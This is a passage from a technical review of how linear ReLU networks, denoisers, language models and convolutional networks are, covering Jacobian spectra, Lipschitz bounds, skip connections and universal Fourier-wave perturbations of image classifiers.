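In the last region along a ray, each logit is a constant plus a slope times t. The class with the largest slope eventually has the largest logit, and its margin over the others grows linearly with t, so its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens in almost every direction, provided that no region's matrix has two identical rows, which would give two classes the same slope. Almost any input, even one unlike anything in the training data, will therefore get a label with probability near 1 if it is scaled up enough.

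In 2018 they measured how much scaling this takes. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network gave some class a probability of 99.9 per cent. They repeated the test on networks that they had specifically trained to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence:

| Training images | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, trained to be unsure |
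|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10^15 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The special training usually postponed the overconfidence but could not prevent it, as the theorem predicts. Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images, because their pixel values exceed 1, and the theorem doesn't apply to a bounded range of pixel values. Even so, when Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, the ordinary networks still assigned a confidence above 95 per cent to at least 98.7 per cent of the clipped inputs.

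In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each training point contributes a bump that fades with distance, and Hein and colleagues prove that the class probabilities become almost equal far from all the data. ReLU networks are overconfident there because their logits keep growing linearly. This explanation applies to inputs far from any training image, so it does not by itself explain why a tiny change to a real photograph can alter the answer.

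### Three meanings of "linear"

People use "linear" for three different properties of a network, and an argument that establishes one of them may not establish the others.

A network is pointwise linear at x if some matrix A satisfies f(x) = Ax. Taken alone, this is trivial, because for any non-zero x and any output y the matrix

```
A = y·xᵀ / |x|²
```

satisfies it (xᵀ is x written as a row). For the toy network with biases at (2, 1), where the output is 2, this gives A = (0.8, 0.4). The Jacobian (0, 2) also gives 2. If x2 rises by 0.01, however, A predicts a rise of 0.004 in the output, while the Jacobian predicts the correct rise of 0.02.

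A network is locally linear at x if f(x + v) = f(x) + J(x)v holds exactly for every sufficiently small step v. ReLU networks, with or without biases, have this property everywhere except on the boundaries between their linear regions.

A network is linear along a line if its output changes at a constant rate along that line. It can have this property without being locally linear. For example, the length of a vector, f(x) = √(x1² + x2²), is positively homogeneous, so it is linear along every ray from the origin and satisfies f(x) = J(x)x. But its level curves are circles, so it isn't linear in any neighbourhood.

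| Function | Matrix that gives the output at x | Exactly linear near x | Linear along the ray from 0 through x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without biases | J(x) | yes | yes |
| ReLU network with biases | J(x), plus a constant | yes | in pieces, then for ever |
| Length of a vector | J(x) | no | yes |
| Typical language model | a modified Jacobian (see below) | no | no |

An adversarial example depends on how the output changes between x and x + v. Pointwise linearity says nothing about that.

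### Bias-free image denoisers

A denoiser takes a noisy image y and estimates the clean one. Mohan and colleagues write the output of a ReLU denoiser as J(y)y + b(y), where b(y) is the constant that the biases contribute in y's region. In 2019 they trained DnCNN, a denoiser with 20 convolutional layers, on a limited range of noise levels. b(y) was small within that range, but beyond it b(y) grew very rapidly and the denoising failed.

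They then removed every additive constant. A bias-free DnCNN trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, still worked well at 90, where the ordinary version did badly. The same was true of three other architectures.

Homogeneity explains part of this. If x is the clean image and n is noise of standard deviation 10, then

```
f(x + 9n) = 9·f(x/9 + n)
```

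Removing noise of 90 from an image is thus the same task as removing noise of 10 from a copy with one ninth of the contrast. The network was trained on this lower noise level, but its training data may not have included such faint images. Experiments show that it can still denoise them, which homogeneity alone does not guarantee.

J(y) depends on y, so Mohan and colleagues' description of a bias-free network as "strictly linear" is too strong. Each row of J(y) holds the weights with which the network averages input pixels to produce one output pixel. These weights spread over a wider area when there is more noise and avoid averaging across edges in the image, whereas a strictly linear filter would use the same weights for every image.

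For a bias-free ReLU denoiser, one matrix gives the output at y, the response to small changes in y, and the output at every positive multiple of y. Its singular values therefore describe how the network denoises y as well as how sensitive the output is to small changes. At a noise level of 50, most of the singular values were close to zero, so the network discarded most directions in the input.

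A single unsuitable component can make a network non-homogeneous. In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, Markou (2026) tested homogeneity on a modern network with 0.82 million parameters by comparing f(a·y) with a·f(y). The relative error was exactly zero when a was a power of two, which computers can multiply by without rounding, and below 0.0001 for factors such as 1.3 and 3.7. Using a single layer normalisation, which divides its input by a measure of the input's spread, raised the error to about 0.9. Markou also chose leaky ReLU over GELU, a popular smooth activation, because GELU is not homogeneous.

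Markou's network was trained on noise of up to about 64 and still improved images with noise of 200. But there was no version with biases for comparison, so the evidence that removing biases causes this robustness comes mainly from Mohan and colleagues.

For an ideal denoiser of Gaussian noise, J(y) would be symmetric and proportional to the covariance of the possible clean images given y. Markou measured the size of J - Jᵀ relative to J and found 0.93, compared with zero for a symmetric matrix. So f(y) = J(y)y can hold exactly even when J(y) is far from that ideal.

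The Jacobian can also be informative without this identity. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) studies three SiT models, which generate images by repeated denoising. It measures how strongly each model's output responds to small changes in the noisy input along the ten most responsive directions. The models that generated better images responded more strongly, although the models' denoising errors hardly differed. This analysis uses J only to describe how the output responds to changes in the input, not to rebuild the output.

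### Language models and the detached Jacobian

Language models are a harder case because their components are not piecewise linear. A transformer language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding vector, then computes an output vector that it uses to predict the next token. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) showed that a set of matrices, one per input token, can reproduce this output vector almost exactly.

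Golden writes each operation as the input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. Golden then computes these factors for one particular prompt, freezes them, and differentiates to get what Golden calls the detached Jacobian. In the Swish activation, z·sigmoid(z), the frozen factor is sigmoid(z). In a normalisation layer it is the divisor, and in attention, which mixes information between tokens, it is the set of mixing weights.

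Freezing a ReLU's factor of 0 or 1 changes nothing, since the factor is constant throughout a region. Freezing Swish's factor makes a large difference. At z = 1, the factor and the output are both 0.731, so the frozen factor times the input gives exactly the right output. The true slope is 0.928, so the slope times the input gives the wrong output. But the slope gives a better estimate of how the output changes. If z rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.094. Multiplying 0.1 by the slope gives 0.093, while multiplying it by the frozen factor gives only 0.073.

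Normalisation is a more extreme example. Doubling its input also doubles the divisor, so the output stays the same, whereas it would double if the divisor were frozen.

Golden first reported a relative error of about one part in a million with 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand with 16-bit. In a revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the error falls below 10^-13 with 64-bit arithmetic for models including Qwen 3 14B. Rounding error would shrink like this as the arithmetic gets more precise, so the identity itself is probably exact. The revision replaces "locally linear" with "pointwise linear". Golden states in both versions that the matrices hold only at the prompt for which they were computed. They would be very different a short distance away from it.

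Golden argues that this matters less for language models, since their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens and there is little need to explore the space between them. That is reasonable if the aim is only to describe how a model handled one prompt, but different matrices can give the same output. Llama 3 multiplies two quantities computed from the same input, Swish(Wx) and Zx, and Golden's first version freezes Swish(Wx) and lets Zx vary. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid inside Swish, and letting Wx vary, would give the same output. However, the matrix would generally have different singular vectors, and Golden uses the singular vectors to interpret the model.

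The best evidence that Golden's choice is meaningful comes from using the matrices on other prompts. Golden took the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the processing of "Here is a painting of the". Qwen 3 8B then continued the second prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden describes these as pilot results and shows one example for each of three models.

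## How a small change grows through the layers, and in which directions

Within a linear region, the singular values of the Jacobian J determine how much a change to the input grows in each direction. J is a product with one weight matrix per layer, so this growth builds up layer by layer. The weights alone give an upper bound on the growth, but this bound is the same for every direction, and growth in most directions is far below it.

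### A ceiling from the weights

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. For an affine map Wx + b it is the largest singular value of W, also known as the spectral norm, because b cancels. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. When functions are nested, the constants multiply at worst. If one function at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the chain multiplies them by at most six. Writing s(W) for the largest singular value of W, this gives

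```
Lipschitz constant of f  ≤  s(W_L) · ... · s(W_2) · s(W_1)
```

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states this bound for any chain of linear or convolutional layers whose activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Leaky ReLU, softplus and the sigmoid all qualify. The SiLU requires a slightly larger factor because its slope reaches about 1.1.

All three matrices of the toy network have a largest singular value of √2, so the bound is 2√2, or about 2.83. At (2, 1) the gradient is (0, 2), which has length 2. Where x1 exceeds 3 and x2 lies between 0 and x1, all four units are on and the gradient is (2, 2). Its length is 2√2, so the bound is this network's true Lipschitz constant.

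*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the factors for other components. Average pooling over blocks of k by k pixels has a factor of 1/k, so 2 by 2 pooling halves the bound. The factor for batch normalisation is the largest ratio of learned scale to stored spread among its channels. The paper gives max pooling a factor of 1, which is correct only if the blocks don't overlap. With windows three pixels wide placed every two pixels, one bright pixel can be the maximum of four windows. Max pooling then copies any change in that pixel four times, which doubles the ℓ2 size of the change.

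A small Lipschitz constant guarantees robustness. If K is the constant for the logits, a perturbation v changes the gap between any two logits by at most √2·K·|v|, so it can't change the class if |v| is less than the gap between the top two logits divided by √2·K. Suppose the correct logit leads by 10, and we want a guarantee against every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 3.9, which is about what results from changing each of the 150,000 numbers in an ImageNet picture by 0.01. K would have to be below about 1.8. In an eight-layer network such as AlexNet, that allows an average factor of only about 1.08 per layer.

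Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds of this kind for AlexNet's layers in the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". A large bound doesn't prove that a damaging perturbation exists, because the true constant may be far smaller.

### Why the ceiling is usually too high

The product bound is popular because it takes little compute. To find s(W), a program repeatedly multiplies a random vector by W and then by Wᵀ until the direction that W stretches most dominates the result. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the product as arguably the most widely used bound for large networks, but notes that it can be much too conservative.

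Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors gives an upper bound on how much a small change can grow. One reason this bound can be loose is that the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies x1 by 10 and x2 by 0.1, and the second multiplies x1 by 0.1 and x2 by 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the bound is 10 × 10 = 100.

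The bound is also loose because it has to hold for every activation function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, including functions with negative slopes, whereas the slope of a ReLU is never below 0. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). Both of its weight matrices have a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2, but its slope is never steeper than 1 because the two units are never active at the same time. If we replace both ReLUs with the absolute value function, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the output becomes 2|x| and the bound is exact. Several newer methods get a tighter bound by using the fact that ReLU slopes lie between 0 and 1.

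The product bound's error compounds with depth. The sawtooth T(x) = ReLU(2x) - ReLU(4x - 2) has a true Lipschitz constant of 2 and a product bound of √40, or about 6.3. Ten nested copies have a true constant of 1,024, but the bound is about 102 million.

To find the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, we would compute the largest singular value of the Jacobian in every linear region and take the maximum. This is easy for a network with nine regions but impractical for one with billions. Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network. Without the exact constant of a large network, we can't tell exactly how far the upper bound is above it.

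### Two directions through twenty layers

The Lipschitz constant describes only the direction in which a network is most sensitive. Other directions can behave very differently. In a chain of 20 identical linear layers that each multiply x1 by 1.1 and x2 by 0.9, a change in x1 grows by a factor of 1.1^20, or 6.7, while a change in x2 shrinks by a factor of 0.9^20, to 0.12 of its original size. Each layer is only about 1.2 times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, but the whole chain is 55 times as sensitive. A change that starts at 45 degrees to the x1 axis comes out only about one degree away from it.

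This relies on every layer stretching the same direction. If a quarter turn follows each layer, half of the layers stretch any given direction and the other half shrink it. Both singular values of the product are then 0.99^10, or about 0.90, although the product bound is still 6.7.

Random rotations between the layers give a result between these two extremes. For these numbers, the logarithm of the stretch, averaged over all directions, happens to be exactly zero, so in the long run the larger singular value neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. Rotations preserve area, so the product of the two singular values is still 0.99^L after L layers, and the smaller one therefore shrinks by about 1 per cent per layer. Even with random rotations, a change in one direction eventually becomes far larger than an equal change in the other, but this takes many more layers.

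These long-run rates are called Lyapunov exponents in the study of dynamical systems. If s_i is the i-th largest singular value of a product of L matrices, the i-th exponent is the limit of log(s_i)/L as L grows. In the example with random rotations, the exponents are 0 and log 0.99.

### What Haas and colleagues prove

Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, study products with the same form as a ReLU network's Jacobian. Each layer is an n by n matrix M = D·W. The entries of W are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. D is a diagonal mask, independent of W, in which each entry is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In an infinitely long product, some mask would eventually switch every unit off and make the whole product zero. To avoid this, they only allow masks that leave at least r units on. They then prove that, with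 probability 1,

```
log(s_i) / L  →  γ_i    for i = 1, ..., r
γ_1 > γ_2 > ... > γ_r
```

as L grows, while the remaining singular values vanish faster than any exponential. Since the rates are strictly different, the ratio of each of the first r singular values to the one before it tends to zero. A deep enough product is therefore dominated by a single direction.

The depth needed for the first singular value to dominate depends heavily on the network's width. Haas and colleagues give an explicit formula for the rates. Without masks (p = 1), the second singular value halves relative to the first with every layer in a network two units wide. In a network 128 units wide, it shrinks by only about 0.4 per cent per layer relative to the first, so it takes roughly 175 layers to halve. With half of the units off, it shrinks by about 0.8 per cent per layer. The 64th singular value, in the middle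 of the spectrum, shrinks much faster relative to the first, by about 29 per cent per layer without masks. So in a wide network of ordinary depth, random weights suppress a large share of the directions but leave a sizeable group at the top with similar singular values.

The variance of the weights shifts all the growth rates by the same amount, so it determines whether the network amplifies or damps small changes overall, but not how much the rates differ between directions.

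Real networks differ from this model. Whether a ReLU is on depends on the weights and the input, while the theorem's masks are independent of both. A convolution also repeats the same few weights across its matrix, so the matrix entries are not independent.

### Why the singular vectors line up

The second theorem of Haas and colleagues treats a deep product as A·B, where A is the later layers and B is the earlier ones. If A's singular values are widely separated, the output directions that A·B stretches most are almost the same as those of A alone.

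Let A be the 20-layer example above, with factors 6.7 and 0.12, and let B be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). B alone stretches its outputs most along a line 58 degrees from the first axis. When B is applied first and then A, the product AB stretches its outputs most along a line only one degree from that axis. A flattens everything into a thin ellipse, and a moderate distortion beforehand barely changes the ellipse's direction.

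The same argument works in reverse for inputs, which matter more for perturbations. If the early layers have widely separated singular values, the input directions to which the whole network is most sensitive are close to those of the early layers alone. (For a single convolution with wrap-around borders, those directions are wave patterns.)

The exact statement assumes a sequence of invertible matrices A whose ratios of successive singular values tend to zero, and a fixed matrix B that satisfies a mild independence condition. A mask that switches off even one unit makes a matrix non-invertible, so this theorem does not directly cover the masked products in the first theorem.

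Haas and colleagues tested the alignment on random products of width 128, using a score that equals 1 when each singular vector of the later layers matches the corresponding one of the full product. When they split the product in the middle, the score was 0.26 with 2 layers, 0.49 with 10 and 0.84 with 20. The match is approximate, and vectors with similar singular values mix with each other, as we would expect from the slow separation at this width.

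### What training adds

Training can widen the gaps. For a deep linear network with fixed masks, trained in infinitesimally small steps, Haas and colleagues show that each singular value s of the whole product changes at a rate proportional to

```
L · s^(2 - 2/L) · (pull of the training error on that direction)
```

With one layer, the exponent is zero, so the size of s doesn't affect how fast it grows. With ten layers, the exponent is 1.8, so a singular value ten times as large as another grows about 63 times as fast under the same pull. Most of the growth therefore happens in directions that are already strong, while weak ones barely change.

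This result extends earlier work on deep linear networks and requires "balanced" layers, whose singular values and directions match from one layer to the next. Ordinary random weights are not balanced, so Haas and colleagues derive nearly the same formula from two other assumptions, exponential scaling with depth and aligned singular vectors. Their two theorems make these assumptions plausible for random weights, but nobody has proved that the assumptions hold during training, and Haas and colleagues say they have not joined the steps into a rigorous result about training.

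When a ten-layer network of this kind was trained on MNIST, its singular values split into a strong and a weak cluster, and the alignment increased. However, the masks stayed fixed for every image, so the trained network was a linear function, and the experiment cannot show how changing activation patterns affect the result.

### How to read a measured spectrum

A matrix with C rows has at most C non-zero singular values, so the Jacobian of a classifier's ten logits has at most ten, regardless of the image size or how the network was trained. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so at least 3,062 perpendicular input directions have no first-order effect on any logit. A low count of non-zero singular values is therefore informative only if the measured layer could have had a higher count.

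*Neural Expansion* (2026) claims that a network trained on CIFAR-10 typically has only 10 to 15 significant singular values, and that over 99.5 per cent of the spectrum is effectively zero. These figures are for the layer before the logits, so the limit of ten does not apply. The paper gives little evidence for this claim. It does not show a CIFAR-10 spectrum, give a cut-off for "significant", or specify which of its several CIFAR-10 networks it means. The appendix it cites covers only a fully connected network trained on MNIST. That network has 512 non-zero singular values, which equals the width of the measured layer.

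The percentage is also less impressive than it looks, because 0.5 per cent means 15 of all 3,072 input directions. The paper's fully connected CIFAR-10 network has only 1,024 units in the layer before the logits, so at least two thirds of its input directions would have a factor of zero even with random weights.

The paper has better evidence on the directions of damaging perturbations, which comes from comparing the gradient of the loss (the error score that training reduces) with the difference between two real images. The five most sensitive input directions often captured 80 to 95 per cent of the loss gradient, but typically only 20 to 40 per cent of an image difference. The first figure is high because, by the chain rule, the gradient's component along each input singular vector contains that vector's singular value as a factor, so the gradient tends to have larger components along directions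 with larger singular values. A step along the gradient can therefore change the output much more than an equally long step towards another image.

*Neural Expansion* also reports that the trained MNIST network behaves linearly about three times as far along its least sensitive directions as along its most sensitive ones. This result is directly relevant to why networks look linear in some directions, but the test is weak. It checks whether the predicted and actual output vectors point almost the same way. In an insensitive direction, both vectors stay close to the original output, so they pass the test even if the small change in output is strongly nonlinear.

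### Flat and steep spectra in trained vision networks

A broader comparison comes from Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*. They measured 26 pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image into a long vector of features instead of class scores, so the number of classes does not limit the rank. They estimated the leading singular values of each encoder's Jacobian from 32 probe directions and summarised them as an effective rank:

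```
effective rank = (sum of singular values)² / (sum of squared singular values)
```

The effective rank is 32 if all 32 values are equal and about 1 if one value is much larger than the rest. It is 1.04 for the 20-layer example above, which has values of 6.7 and 0.12.

The table shows eight of the encoders. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional, and the ViT models are transformers for images. The last two columns use random noise as input instead of photographs.

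| Encoder | Architecture | Photographs | Noise | Noise, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 29.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 28.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
| MAE | ViT-B/16 | 27.9 | 19.1 | 31.4 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B/14 | 24.2 | 14.5 | 28.9 |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 18.3 | 31.7 |
| ConvNeXt Base | ConvNeXt | 18.7 | 7.0 | 31.9 |
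| ConvNeXt Large | ConvNeXt | 14.1 | 9.3 | 32.0 |

Much of the concentration in a few directions is learned. With random weights, the leading singular values are nearly equal in almost every network. This fits the formula of Haas and colleagues, which predicts that these values separate slowly in wide networks. On noise inputs, training lowered the effective rank of all 26 encoders, by 12.5 on average.

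After training, Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV still respond about equally to many input directions. Barlow Twins is the clearest example of such a flat spectrum. A value of 28.8 means only that the leading 32 singular values are similar, and it doesn't show how quickly the rest fall off across the roughly 150,000 input directions.

Chung and Kim attribute the flat spectra of Barlow Twins and VICReg to their training objectives, which penalise correlations between output features. If small random changes to an image are equally strong in all directions, the resulting output changes have a covariance proportional to J·Jᵀ. If all the features varied equally and independently, J·Jᵀ would be proportional to the identity, and all of J's singular values would be equal.

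This reasoning is plausible for VICReg, which penalises correlations within each set of altered images. It doesn't quite work for Barlow Twins, which correlates the outputs for two independently altered copies, because the effects of independent alterations average out. It also doesn't explain SwAV, which groups images into clusters and has no such penalty, but still has the highest rank in the suite. These three are also the only ResNet-50s that Chung and Kim tested, so their architecture may help them keep a flat spectrum during training. The obvious comparison would be a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary labels.

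Chung and Kim also followed the effective rank through the layers, using noise as input. It stayed high throughout Barlow Twins, but in DINOv2 it fell to about 4 in the middle of the network and then partly recovered. Later layers can amplify a direction that has become weak, but they cannot restore one that an earlier layer has set to exactly zero.

### Sensitivity depends on the input

The columns for photographs and noise differ because a network's spectrum depends on its input. In the toy network, for example, the length of the gradient ranges from 0 to 2√2.

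Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, mapped this variation for fully connected networks. For each input x they computed the exponent log(s_1)/L, where s_1 is the largest singular value of J(x) and L is the network's actual depth, with no limit taken as depth grows. For the toy network this exponent is 0.23 at (2, 1) and 0.35 at (5, 1). In their trained networks, the inputs with large positive exponents, where small changes grew most, formed ridges between the regions that the network assigned to different classes.

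*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) studies networks in which a continuous flow replaces the separate layers. Penalizing large Lyapunov exponents during training made these networks more robust, but the tasks had only two input dimensions.

### Starting close to an isometry

An isometry preserves all distances, so all its singular values are 1. If the Jacobian of a whole network is close to an isometry, researchers call this dynamical isometry. Haas and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2017 and 2018. That work studied how signals pass through very wide random networks, in order to find out when deep networks can be trained. If changes in every direction grow or shrink exponentially through the layers, so do the corrections that training sends back.

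A linear network is an isometry if every layer is a rotation, because a product of rotations is a rotation. All its singular values are then 1, whether it has 20 layers or 2,000, and the product bound is exact. A ReLU layer with half of its n units off is not an isometry, because it sends n/2 independent directions to zero. Larger weights can restore the average length of a signal, but not the missing directions.

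The network can avoid the loss by passing each number along as a pair of ReLU units. This is the same method that turned skip connections into ordinary layers. With rotation matrices in between, the whole network starts out both exactly linear and an exact isometry. Training then changes the weights, and the construction doesn't force the singular values to stay equal.

### What skip connections change

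A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the output of the layers it bypasses, so the block's Jacobian is I + G, where I is the identity matrix and G is the Jacobian of the bypassed layers. If the largest singular value of G, g, is less than 1, every singular value of I + G lies between 1 - g and 1 + g.

In a network of 20 blocks with g = 0.1 and no skip connections, every change would shrink to at most 0.1^20 of its original size. With skip connections, every change ends up between 0.9^20 and 1.1^20 times its original size, or between 0.12 and 6.7 times. The example with two directions reached these limits, which require G to push along the same direction in every block. If G's output is always perpendicular to the incoming change, each block lengthens the change by a factor of only √1.01, so it grows by about 10 per cent over 20 blocks. In a wide network with random weights,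 two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the growth is usually close to this.

Skip connections therefore keep changes in weak directions from vanishing, but they also raise the upper bound on how much a change can grow. Zhang and colleagues use a factor of 1 + s(W_1)·s(W_2) for each two-layer block of a ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections. If both spectral norms are 1, the bound for 20 blocks is 2^20, about a million, compared with 1 for the same layers without skips. They also rank architectures by such bounds, from DenseNet121 as the least robust to the transformer ViT-B/16 as the most robust, and report that their experiments largely agree. But they derive the ranking mainly from the number of factors in each bound. Differences in the size of the factors or the looseness of the bounds could easily reverse it, and they present it only as a trend.

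Even with skip connections, the spectrum can narrow greatly in a language model. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) multiplies the Jacobians of successive layers and computes an effective rank from the squared singular values. This measure is never higher than Chung and Kim's for the same spectrum. In OLMo, an openly published language model, the last layer alone had an effective rank of about 4,006 before training, so it scaled nearly all directions by similar amounts. All the layers together had an effective rank of about 326, lower by a factor of 12. Training reduced this to about 42, a further factor of 8.

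In the trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 input directions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer and only 6.7 for the full stack of layers. The effective rank is calculated from squared singular values, which gives the largest ones most of the weight, so the other directions may still have some effect.

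## What convolution adds: sensitivity to wave patterns

The singular vectors of a general weight matrix can point in any direction, but those of a convolution with wrap-around borders are each a wave pattern of a single frequency, so we know their form before training starts. Tsuzuku and Sato used this to predict which perturbations would disturb a convolutional network on almost any image, and tested the prediction on trained networks.

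### Why a wave stays a wave

A convolution adds up shifted copies of its input, each multiplied by one of the filter's weights. Shifting a wave around a circle of pixels moves its peaks but keeps its frequency, and waves of the same frequency add up to another wave of that frequency (or to zero). So a convolution can only shift and rescale a wave.

The four-pixel filter (1, -1) from the start of the report does this to three waves:

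```
(1,  1,  1,  1)  →  (0,  0,  0,  0)    gain 0
(1,  0, -1,  0)  →  (1,  1, -1, -1)    gain √2
(1, -1,  1, -1)  →  (2, -2,  2, -2)    gain 2
```

The gain is the ℓ2 length of the output divided by that of the input. A constant signal has gain 0 and an alternating one has gain 2. The wave with one cycle shifts by half a pixel and has gain √2, as does its shifted copy (0, 1, 0, -1). These four inputs are perpendicular, and their outputs are either perpendicular or zero, so the waves are the filter's singular vectors and the gains are its singular values.

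For a circle of N pixels, it is easier to write the waves with complex numbers. A wave with k cycles has the value e^(2πikj/N) at pixel j, where i is the square root of -1, so moving one pixel along multiplies it by e^(2πik/N). A filter with weights w_0, w_1, w_2 and so on then has

```
gain(k) = | w_0 + w_1·e^(2πik/N) + w_2·e^(4πik/N) + ... |
```

With N = 4 and the filter (1, -1), this is |1 - i^k|, which gives 0, √2, 2 and √2 for k from 0 to 3. (On four pixels, three cycles look the same as one cycle running backwards.)

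These complex waves are called Fourier basis functions, and any signal is a sum of them. In an image, each one is a pattern of parallel stripes with some number of cycles across and some number down. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 of them.

### From one filter to a linear network

Tsuzuku and Sato extend this to layers with several channels, building on the work of Sedghi and colleagues. Each frequency has its own matrix, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. For a layer that turns three colour channels into 64, each matrix is 64 by 3. Each singular vector of the layer is a single wave in a particular mix of channels.

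If we stack such layers without activations, their small matrices multiply separately at each frequency, so the singular vectors of the whole stack are still single waves. For example, a stack of ten layers with the filter (1, -1) has gains of 0, 32, 1,024 and 32 at the four frequencies. Convolutions with one channel always share their singular vectors, so differences in gain compound with depth, as in the earlier example with two directions. Layers with several channels share only the frequencies, and the mix of channels stretched most may differ from layer to layer. Some proofs about random convolutional networks use the same decomposition by frequency.

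A skip connection only adds each input wave to its filtered version, so the frequencies stay separate. With the filter (1, -1), the gains become 1, √5, 3 and √5, so the layer no longer removes the constant signal. At test time, batch normalisation can be merged into the convolution before it, so the result still applies.

A layer with stride 2 computes its output only at every second position. If we keep the first and third of four pixels, the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) and the alternating signal (1, -1, 1, -1) both become (1, 1), so later layers receive the same input for both. This sampling step preserves (1, 0, 1, 0) and deletes (0, 1, 0, 1), which are both equal mixes of the constant and alternating waves. In an image, stride s merges s² frequencies, so a singular vector of a layer with stride 2 can combine up to four waves. The same holds for average pooling.

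### Where the proof stops

All these propositions leave out the activations. A ReLU turns the one-cycle wave (1, 0, -1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), which is a mix of all three frequencies:

```
(1, 0, 0, 0) = ¼·(1, 1, 1, 1) + ½·(1, 0, -1, 0) + ¼·(1, -1, 1, -1)
```

Even within one linear region, where the network is affine, its masks switch a channel on at some positions and off at others. The rows of a masked matrix are therefore no longer shifted copies of each other, and its singular vectors are generally not waves.

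Tsuzuku and Sato acknowledge that the linear approximation may not hold well in deep networks, and they expect only that waves will still disturb the hidden layers. The propositions don't determine which frequency has the largest gain, because that depends on the weights. The averaging filter (½, ½) is as narrow as (1, -1), but its gains are 1, 0.71, 0 and 0.71, so it preserves the constant signal and removes the alternating one.

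### Universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation v that changes a network's answer on a large share of inputs. The usual measure is the fooling rate, the percentage of images x for which the network classifies x + v differently from x. It counts every changed answer, including a wrong answer that becomes right.

If a network were affine, adding v to any image would change the logits by the same amount, so a direction that strongly affects one image would strongly affect them all. Tsuzuku and Sato use this to connect universal perturbations to the claim that networks are vulnerable because they behave linearly.

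In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal perturbations by adjusting a perturbation on one image after another until it fooled the network often enough. These perturbations changed over 80 per cent of the predictions of various ImageNet networks. Tsuzuku and Sato replaced this optimisation with a much simpler attack. The attacker specifies a wave with two whole numbers, the cycles across and down, adds it to every colour channel, and clips the result to valid pixel values. The attacker needs to see only the predicted labels.

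In 2018 they tested the attack on five datasets of small images. The waves had an ℓ∞ size of 10/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 30/255 for the others. Each cell gives the fooling rate in per cent for random noise of the same ℓ∞ size, then for the wave:

| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 / 0.4 | 55.8 / 90.2 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.4 / 12.5 | 11.4 / 48.1 | 8.3 / 83.7 | 12.6 / 56.9 |
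| SVHN | 3.1 / 64.9 | 5.2 / 90.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 / 63.3 | 8.1 / 82.3 | 6.8 / 72.2 | 5.4 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0 / 83.4 | 26.4 / 93.7 | 25.9 / 95.8 | 22.5 / 72.3 |

Waves did far more damage than noise in most cases. A wave's ℓ2 norm is only about 1.2 times that of uniform noise with the same ℓ∞ limit, which is too small a difference to explain this. MNIST is the main exception, since neither had much effect on three of the four networks there. The zeros for VGG on SVHN are odd, but a network that had failed to train and gave every image the same label would produce them.

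Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max pooling, which the propositions do not cover, made LeNet and DenseNet less sensitive. But VGG also uses max pooling, and it was among the most sensitive networks on three of the datasets.

Changing a single pixel as much as possible had almost no effect on any network. This is a reasonable comparison with the wave on CIFAR images, where the wave has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5 and turning one black pixel white has a size of about 1.7. The comparison would not be reasonable on ImageNet images, where a wave of 20/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 21.

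They also tested a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In most cases it had no especially sensitive frequencies and was less affected by the waves. This supports the idea that convolution is responsible for this sensitivity, although the network also differs from a WideResNet in depth and accuracy.

For ImageNet, they used one wave for all images and all four architectures:

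| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
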